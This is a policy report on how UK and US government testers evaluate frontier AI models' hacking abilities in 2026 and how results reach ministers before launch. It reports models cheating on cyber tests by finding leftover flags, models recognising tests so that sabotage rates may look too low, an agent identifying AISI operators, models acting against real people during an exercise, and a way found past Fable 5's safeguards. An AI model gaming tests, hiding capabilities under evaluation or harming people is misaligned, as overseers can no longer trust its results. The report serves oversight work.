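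In results AISI published in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025.

Counting the steps a model completes makes a range more useful for early warning. Getting halfway through an attack suggests that a later model may finish it. A test that records only success or failure would give no warning before the first success. AISI recommended this kind of partial credit in 2024.

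The harder range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a way in that the designers did not know about.

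On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke in on every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public eight weeks before the first customers got GPT-6 Astra. An official who relied on the older model's failures would have had little time to learn that newer models could break in.

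Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes some limits of the result. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. No security team was watching for intruders, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. But the models had no internet access or login details, and AISI regards the result as a minimum for what they can do. In its next version, AISI plans to test breaking in from outside and moving around inside the network separately.

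Testers can also save time by doing runs in parallel. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and half of the 12 runs took at least 15.4 hours, so together they must have taken at least 124 hours. AISI tested the model over four days in November, which is at most 96 hours, so some of the runs must have overlapped. A typical run cost $168, so money was hardly an obstacle.

Running attempts in parallel can't shorten any single attempt, though. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, so testers with only one day of access would have had to stop most of its attempts before the model succeeded. As models become able to work on a problem for longer, each attempt may take up more of the access period.

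AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI launched it, so staff could have known the outcome in time, but the public learned of it two weeks after the launch. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber work and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The test may have influenced those restrictions, or OpenAI may have planned them anyway because of its own assessment. It is unclear whether AISI ran GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy before or after that model's release in September.

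AISI published the Mythos Preview result after Anthropic announced the model and did not say when it ran the tests, so it is unclear whether its staff saw the first success before the announcement.

### What testers ask for

In 2024 AISI asked for enough time to test thoroughly, check the results and report to the developer before launch. It referred to its three tiers rather than a fixed number of days. It also asked for the reduced-safeguard version alongside the customer version, the ability to switch filters on and off, and permission to train the model further. Regular conversations with the developer's engineers matter too, because they already know which prompts and tools work well. Without that help, a tester can easily spend the first days of a short window rediscovering them.

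AISI was also considering whether to do most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the one due for release. This could add weeks to the testing window, but AISI had no settled way to decide how similar the proxy had to be. Only the newer of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

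In the EU Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most of the risks and testing methods the Code covers. This includes the time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The chapter sets this standard for a developer's own testing teams and requires developers to give independent outside evaluators adequate time under the same provision. Because the figure is an example, a developer that offers three days does not automatically breach the Code, but it would have to explain why its case is unusual.

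The 30 calendar days under Order 14409 contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a full American review is just long enough to meet the European standard of 20 business days. That would leave at most two working days to brief a minister and respond before trusted partners received the model.

The Code also covers resources that help evaluators do more in the same number of days, including enough computing power to repeat tests and engineers who can check whether a bug or a refusal has lowered a score. Developers may not store or analyse the outside evaluators' tests without permission, because they could otherwise train their next model on the questions, and a good score would no longer mean much.

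These provisions don't guarantee that an outsider will test every model. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The Code also doesn't require the developer to choose a government institute.

AISI's estimates are two years old, and testing may have become faster. AISI has since published a tool that ends a test once the result is precise enough, and another that helps staff follow what an agent did. These should save time on automated tests and analysis, but much less on human studies, because volunteers still have to do the work.

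### Errors that reassure and errors that alarm

It takes much less time to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it can't. One genuine success proves the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt, and each fix they try takes time. Short testing windows are therefore especially likely to leave officials believing that a dangerous model is harmless.

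Limits on the model's working time have the same effect. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the ranges. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A criminal gang or foreign intelligence service that is willing to pay can set a much higher limit than a tester who needs results within days.

Too few attempts can also hide a danger. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

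**chance that all *n* attempts fail = (1 − p)^n**

If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, it will fail all of five attempts 59% of the time and all of ten attempts 35% of the time. With 50 attempts, the chance that it fails every time falls to about 0.5%. An attacker may not mind failing nine times, so a 10% success rate can be dangerous even though a short test will often miss it.

Testers can underestimate a model because it refused, because they tested an early checkpoint, or because they misread where it failed. The early Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was little evidence of how skilled it was with industrial machinery. AISI pointed this out when it published the result, but someone who saw only the score could have concluded that power stations and factories were safe from the model.

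Models may also notice that they are being tested, and behave better or hide what they can do. Disguising a test is hard. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent on its research platform had named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed some of its recent research, even though staff had taken steps to prevent this. *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, Clauday's summary of a study AISI published the same month, reports the researchers' caution that the models' ability to recognise a test might have made the rate of sabotage look too low. Staff need time to build more convincing scenarios and compare how the model behaves in them, and this work is easy to drop when a launch is close.

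Other errors cause false alarms. If testers improve their prompts on the tasks they later use for scoring, the score will overstate what the model can do on new tasks. The two institutes avoided this in 2024 by keeping a separate set of practice tasks. A public challenge and its solution may also be in a model's training data, which is one reason AISI wrote 32 of its 47 hacking challenges itself.

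Cheating is a more troublesome source of false alarms. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. If a model finds the flag in a file that the testers left behind by mistake, for example, the program will record a break-in that never took place. Staff can catch this by reading the record of the run, but that takes a long time when the run is long. A short window can therefore also cause false alarms, because it leaves less time to check the successes.

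Easy targets can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off a security alarm, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. Results from a version with reduced safeguards can also mislead a minister who thinks they show what any customer could do on launch day. They are closer to what someone could do with a stolen copy or after getting past the filters.

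Giving a model internet access can make a test more realistic, but testing can itself cause harm. This happened in July 2026, when models acted against real people during an exercise of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

Checking a single success for cheating or a faulty set-up is usually much faster than ruling out a danger. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in took just over five hours. Staff who read the record of that run the next morning could have told a minister by the afternoon that the model had probably broken into a hardened network. They could then have used the remaining runs to measure how reliably it could do so.

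## How findings travel from testers to ministers

Testers may know within a day that a model has broken into a hardened network, but they can't postpone its launch or repair a hospital's computers, so they have to tell someone who can. In both Britain and the United States, the finding has to pass through several offices first, and officials have described that route publicly only in general terms.

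### The British route

In Britain a worrying result goes first from the testing team to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. Above him are the senior officials and ministers of the parent department. Until July 2026 that was DSIT, whose secretary of state sat in the cabinet, and since then it has been the Cabinet Office. The move probably shortened the route for the most serious findings, because the Cabinet Office runs COBR, the government's emergency committee, and houses the staff of the national security adviser, who advises the prime minister on threats. While the institute belonged to DSIT, officials had to take a finding to another department to reach the adviser's staff or COBR.

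The lines of responsibility imply this route, but official statements are vaguer. When the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, set out its functions, it promised to establish "clear information-sharing channels" with policymakers, international partners and private companies, but it gave no deadline and named no office. Parallel Parliament records that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, cited "commercial and security sensitivities" when refusing to tell Parliament about tests. Neither statement sets out a procedure for telling ministers about a result, though the government may have an unpublished one.

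The institute can also write to the prime minister directly, as it did in November 2026 with its general warning about AI.

Ministers normally convene COBR for an emergency that has started or is about to, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A test result from an unreleased model doesn't fit that pattern well, because the developer could still delay the launch. It is unclear what result would lead ministers to convene the committee. A finding about hacking might reach the security side of government sooner through the National Cyber Security Centre. Its specialists reviewed the design of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, and would understand at once the significance of a model breaking into it.

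The number of steps matters because a launch can come soon after testing ends. AISI's recorded tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ended on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model the following Tuesday. Suppose staff had sent a written finding to the director on Monday morning, and the director, the department's officials and the minister's private office had each in turn spent one working day on it. The minister would have read it on Wednesday evening, a day after the launch. A phone call on Friday afternoon would have reached the minister almost four days before the launch.

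### The American route

In the United States, findings go from the director of the US centre through NIST, the centre's parent body, to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. NIST announced in May 2026 that, under Lutnick's direction, the centre had become industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

Findings can also reach other agencies through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which the centre set up in November 2024 with specialists from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and other agencies. NIST says members give regular feedback on the evaluations, so the information it mentions goes mainly to the centre. A weapons expert at the Energy Department may well tell superiors there about an alarming result out of habit and good sense, but NIST does not present the taskforce as a way to brief the cabinet.

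Sean Cairncross heads the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is closer to the president and made the September request to delay British testing.

Executive Order 14409 added another route in June, through the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the order divided responsibility for testing and did not give the centre the main role. Some officials believed it assigned a new group to work the centre was already doing. CISA was also in poor shape to take on more work. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

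A developer with a dangerous new model therefore had many people to talk to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the bodies the company had dealt with over ten weeks that spring: the cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several national security agencies. With so many routes, an alarming result is less likely to get stuck behind one official who is away or unconvinced. But each office may assume that another has told the president. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy that summer as "ad-hoc".

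### The US centre's changes in 2026

In June, administration officials, including Cairncross, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies.

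Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, he asked that the centre be allowed to publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. The letter was addressed to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick, whose department includes the centre, received only a copy, as did four other senior officials. Budd evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

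The pause was tied to putting the order into effect, but it continued after the White House finished its testing framework in August, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as no longer publishing its research. Some American findings still reach the public, at least about foreign models and with British help. The British institute's website lists, above entries from late July, a joint assessment with the American centre of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The assessment, which the institute called preliminary, found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

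The centre also kept losing its leaders. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was out after four days as director in April, Axios reported. Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director while running the rest of that large standards agency. Compared with a permanent director who knows the commerce secretary well, an acting one may have less time to follow the tests and less standing to call the secretary on the day of a bad result.

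Meanwhile the centre's staff came under new superiors. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre in about April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press described informal reporting to a White House office, which fits that plan.

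President Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's job as the administration's AI czar is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead, Reuters reported. The force's role when a test goes badly is unclear. But Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he could in principle combine the NSA's classified scores and the centre's results in one briefing.

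In the Associated Press story on ABC News, some argued that working closer to Trump could give the testers more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that the White House would politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work.

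Reporting to Cairncross's office helps with early warning because a tester is then one conversation away from someone who can call a developer's chief executive. The administration's complaint about coordination suggests that the old route through Commerce was slow or unreliable.

The worry about independence is harder to test, mainly because the public reports have stopped. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But Cairncross helped to stop the reports and is now meant to supervise some of the people who wrote them, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if it happened. Britain has also moved its testers towards the centre of government, but the worry is easier to check there because AISI still publishes. Its reports of September and December 2026 were unflattering to OpenAI, a company the British government works with closely. The White House could get most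 of the benefit of keeping testers close, with less of the risk, if it let the US testing centre publish again after each launch.

### Obstacles along the way

Developers share unreleased models in confidence, and that confidentiality can still apply when a finding reaches ministers. In May 2024 the British institute published its first results, which covered five models, and identified them only by colours such as red and purple, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported. It did so even though the models were already public. A minister can presumably ask which model is which. It is less certain that the minister could tell the chief executive of a hospital trust or a bank, because the confidentiality terms in the access agreements are not public.

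Classification causes a similar problem inside government. The benchmark under Order 14409 is classified, while the American centre leads mainly unclassified evaluations. Someone without the right clearance can't see the NSA's score, and the centre's staff may have to interpret their own results without knowing that another agency has found the model much more dangerous. An official who sees both can combine the results, but the resulting briefing is classified too.

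The developer often hears before the minister does. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times what happens after the team shares a problem with a company: "They try to fix it, report something back to us" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Telling the company first is useful because its engineers can spot a faulty setting that made a result look worse than it was, and only they can repair the model. But in the November example, giving OpenAI two working days to comment would have delayed the minister's briefing from Wednesday to Friday, three days after launch. It is not public whether any agreement entitles a developer to comment before ministers hear. Checking a result doesn't require this order, since an official could tell the minister at the same time as the developer and explain that the result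 is provisional.

The wording of a finding can also make it harder for a minister to act on. Specialists hedge, usually correctly. When the UK government launched the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it stressed that the results came from controlled tests and were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks today. A minister who has to decide within days whether to call a company needs something closer to a prediction. If the caveats are long enough, waiting for more evidence will always seem the safest choice, even though the model will be on sale by the time that evidence arrives.

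Testers can be careful and still give ministers a date to plan around. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones at hacking, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking skills some time between January and April 2027. A health minister can use that estimate, even though the gap may shrink or grow.

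### No agreed level for telling a minister

In June 2026 the White House acted within hours on a warning from Amazon rather than from its own testers. According to Anthropic, American officials and AISI had helped it attack the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before the model's release on 9 June, and the groups involved spent thousands of hours on the work in total. Three days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his company's researchers had found a way past those safeguards (Sy and Hudgins, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). The Commerce Department imposed export controls the same day, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model.

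The two sides still disagree about how serious the finding was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that administration officials felt Anthropic had brushed off their concerns, and that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced Mythos 5. A source close to Anthropic told the channel that officials gave the company no details when they asked it to take the model down within 90 minutes. Anthropic later repeated the test on older models, and every one it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the American centre had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

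If Anthropic is right, officials skipped a comparison with models already on sale, a step the British and American testers had taken in 2024. A phone call from a chief executive does not include such a comparison unless somebody asks for it. It is not public whether anyone asked the centre on 12 June, or what its staff would have answered that day.

Anthropic concluded that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a way around a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it proposed scoring each such method on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the method Amazon discovered would score very low on the first point. A developer benefits from a scale that makes its own product look safe, so governments would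 want to set the levels themselves. Officials could still sensibly ask these four questions about any alarming result.

The proposal concerns safeguards, but ministers would also need a threshold for what a model can do. The classified threshold in Order 14409 identifies models for early review, not findings that ministers need to hear about urgently. An institute and its ministers could agree in advance on a short list of such findings. For example, the institute could report the first unaided break-in to a network like Zero Energy to the minister within 24 hours, before it has finished checking the result. A list would produce some false alarms, but it would also spare testers from having to decide alone whether a result is urgent enough to report to a minister.

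### Briefings before a launch

Little has been published about senior officials hearing test results before a launch. Apart from the briefings on Claude Mythos Preview, the best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its limited release on 26 June 2026, and that Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman spoke on 24 June to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Lutnick was the cabinet member responsible for the testing centre, yet he was asking the developer's chief executive about this two days before the first customers got the model.

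Officials heard from the company in these meetings. The centre did further tests after the limited release, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios reported that by 7 July the administration had no objection to a general launch two days later. A White House official denied that the administration had given any "green light", since none was needed. Somebody senior presumably heard the centre's results before 7 July. If so, the briefing came no more than 11 days after partners got the model and at least two days before the public did.

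| Model | Who heard, and when | Whose results | Days before first outside release | Days before general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | White House officials, early June 2026 | OpenAI's | 16 to 25 | 29 to 38 |
| GPT-5.6 | Commerce secretary, 24 June | OpenAI's, as far as is known | 2 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 | Senior officials, by 7 July (inferred) | The American centre's | None: after release | At least 2 |
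| GPT-6 Astra | The administration, by 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's | At least 27 | At least 27 |
| Unnamed model, 2024 | British chancellor, date not established | The British institute's | Not established | Not established |

The range for early June assumes a meeting between the 1st and the 10th. The last row is based on AISI's remark that the chancellor used the Budget in early 2024 to announce that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment. The chancellor must have known of the test by then, but may have heard about it only after the model's launch and may never have seen the scores.

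Other contacts between developers and officials don't belong in the table. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to state and federal officials in Washington on 21 April 2026, but a company's demonstration of its own product is not an independent test. Government testers worked on Fable 5 before its release, but it is not established whether their results reached more senior officials before 9 June.

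The longest warnings in the table came from OpenAI. Officials can get a good deal of notice from a developer that chooses to give it. Little is known about what they learn from their own testers, or when. In the one American case where a date can be inferred, the centre's results came too late for officials to prepare for misuse by the first partners, but just in time for them to object to the general launch.

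Documents that would fill the gap probably exist. On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the complete text of the White House framework under the Freedom of Information Act (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It sued four departments and offices on 1 September, also seeking the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The Information reported that the cyber director's office later withheld key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month.

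The framework might show who is supposed to hear about a dangerous result. To learn who did hear, and when, outsiders would need the centre's dated briefing notes, the minutes of the TRAINS Taskforce and the calendars of Lutnick and Cairncross. In Britain, they would need the institute's written advice to ministers, any standing instruction on which results require an immediate briefing, and a record of whether COBR has ever met about an unreleased model. The confidentiality clauses in both countries' agreements with developers would show whom a minister may tell.

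## What governments can do before launch

The best-documented case of a government learning about a dangerous model before launch is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking skills. Anthropic told American officials about the danger at least nine days before it announced the model, and there is no public evidence that a government test played any part in alerting them.

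### The Mythos Preview warning

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to the model's system card. When the company first told officials is not public. A data leak revealed the model's existence on 26 March. Three days later, according to the news site Claw Times (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" in 2026. The Miami Herald reported that the company briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities before giving it to anyone else.

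On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give the model to a limited group, initially about 50 members, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in their own software. Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026) pointed out that the group included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. The company expected the head start to be short, predicting that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (Fortune, 2026).

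That same Tuesday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks at the Treasury and urged them to protect their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, which must have made it easier to gather them. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting in a television interview.

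CISA, the cyber defence agency, waited much longer for the model. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios reported that CISA still had no access. According to TechYes' *Anthropic mythos preview cisa left out* (2026), the Commerce Department and the NSA were reportedly using the model by then, and an Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA. CISA got access only in June, without clear instructions. Defense One (2026) reports that federal technology leaders had complained privately that the national cyber director's office had not explained how to use the model to look for flaws.

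President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, published by Free Malaysia Today, attributes the order to concern about Mythos.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who acted | How officials knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff begin using an early version | Anthropic | Not established |
| By 29 March | Senior American officials hear of the danger | Anthropic | The developer told them |
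| Before 7 April, exact date not public | AISI gets an early checkpoint | Anthropic and AISI | Access for a government test; date of first results not public |
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds general release and supplies about 50 partners | Anthropic | The developer told them |
| 7 April | Bank chiefs hear a warning at the Treasury | Bessent and Powell | The developer, as far as is known |
| By 21 April | Commerce and the NSA reportedly use the model | US agencies | Their own use |
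| 2 June | President signs the executive order | Trump | The developer, agencies' own use and published British tests |

It is not public when British ministers first heard about the model, or whether they heard from AISI or from Anthropic.

The last column limits what the case can prove. Anthropic found the danger, told officials about it and chose to hold the model back. The case is therefore good evidence that a cautious developer can give a government useful notice, but almost no evidence about whether government testing would have produced the same warning. If Anthropic had kept quiet, AISI's early checkpoint might have let its staff raise the alarm in time, but outsiders can't tell without the dates of their results and briefings.

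Government tests could still have helped officials decide whether to believe the company. A developer that calls its product alarmingly powerful is also advertising it, so an official might reasonably want an independent assessment before warning the banks. AISI published one later in April, after Bessent and Powell had acted.

### Five responses and how long they take

Officials can ask the developer to delay the launch or to release the model in stages. In June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch, and a source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had planned an open launch, so the request delayed general release by 13 days. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best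 tools from cyber defenders, among others.

Stronger safeguards take longer because people have to build and test them. After Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. American officials lifted their restrictions 18 days after imposing them, which was enough time to build and test the filter and negotiate. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A broader improvement probably needs at least a month. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on this problem.

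Repairing government systems takes even longer. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in about a month of tests, and that 99% of them had not yet been addressed when Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 additional members and reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 such flaws by June.

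The June order gave agencies until 2 July, 86 days after the Mythos announcement, to take first steps such as issuing binding security directives for civilian systems and setting up a clearinghouse for information about flaws. The deadline applied to instructions and plans, not finished repairs. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027. Agencies can take some steps sooner, such as backing up data or disconnecting old machines, without knowing which flaws a model will find.

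Governments can warn the operators of critical infrastructure in less than a day if there are few of them. Bessent and Powell could gather the heads of the largest banks in one room. Reaching thousands of hospitals and water companies takes written guidance, and the only dated example was slow. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that anyone may share, is dated 28 April, three weeks after the announcement. It also wrongly gives the date of the model's preview as 14 April, a week after the actual date. Officials could prepare most of such a bulletin before they have a test result, since the advice to a hospital will be much the same for any model.

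Officials can also prepare a public statement, which need not take long. Publishing it before launch may do harm, however. Claw Times reported that shares in cybersecurity companies fell the day after the leak revealed that Mythos existed, and an official warning could have a larger effect. Criminals could also learn from it which model to try to steal. A government can avoid much of this harm by holding the statement until launch day, unless the public needs to act sooner.

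| Response | Example from 2026 | Time | Needs the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a staged release | GPT-5.6 | In place by launch; 13 more days before general release | Yes |
| Ask for stronger safeguards | Fable 5's new filter | Up to 18 days, including tests and talks | Yes |
| Repair government systems | CISA and Mythos Preview | At least 55 days to get the model; repairs take longer | For access to the model |
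| Warn infrastructure operators | Bank chiefs; California bulletin | Same day; 21 days | No, unless confidentiality terms forbid it |
| Prepare a public statement | Hassett's interview about the bank meeting | Within six days of the meeting | No, with the same exception |

Each of these times comes from a single case, and most of the cases followed a public announcement, when officials could speak freely. Officials who still have to keep a model secret may need longer to warn anyone.

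### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department went much further on 12 June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Although the action came after launch, it showed how far American officials might go if a developer refused a request. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

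A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026). Anthropic argued that treating every developer this way would in effect stop all new frontier releases. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed with the company that other models could do everything Fable 5 had done in the demonstration.

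According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also used a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick said he acted because of this risk.

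Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has fairly regularly sent private letters of this kind to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. But this one covered every foreign national in the world, whatever their intended use of the model. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and Mayer Brown listed the case as open at the end of June.

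Export law is an awkward way to delay a launch because it restricts access only for foreigners. The order stopped Fable 5 completely only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked passports could have kept selling its model in the United States, where criminals could still have misused it.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In the letter ending the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its own engineers available during tests. The published promises do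 not guarantee the government a minimum number of days for testing, even after its most forceful action of the year.

### Choosing which companies get a model

In early July a White House official told Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. Quartz (2026) reported that the change was still under way and that a new programme, Gold Eagle, would create a central government body to approve partners. Both accounts are based on CNBC's unnamed sources. The White House called participation voluntary.

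Control over the list could help with early warning by letting officials put hospitals, power companies or CISA near the front of the queue, which would have saved CISA a two-month wait in the spring. But no law explicitly gives the White House this control. Under the June order, the government and the developer choose partners together, and an article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block compulsory clearance unless Congress had authorised it.

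The administration may not need a law if companies are afraid to refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an analysis by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, described the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. It also warned that a president could secretly approve one party's national committee for early access before an election and leave out the other's. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also opposed the restrictions, warning that the United States would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

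*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that the programme's results are still unclear and that the wider testing framework was still unpublished in October.

### Legal powers to delay a release

British ministers can only ask a developer to wait, though the National Cyber Security Centre can warn hospitals and banks without anyone's permission. Britain also had no control over a suspension in June that covered all foreigners, including British users and testers. Talks between Anthropic and American officials ended it. The European Commission has more power than Britain because it has been able to restrict a model's sale in the EU since August.

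Congress hasn't given the government a general power to delay a release either. The Commerce Department can use export controls, though the doubts already described apply. In July, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The Senate draft from September would let the government block unsafe models. It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan reported.

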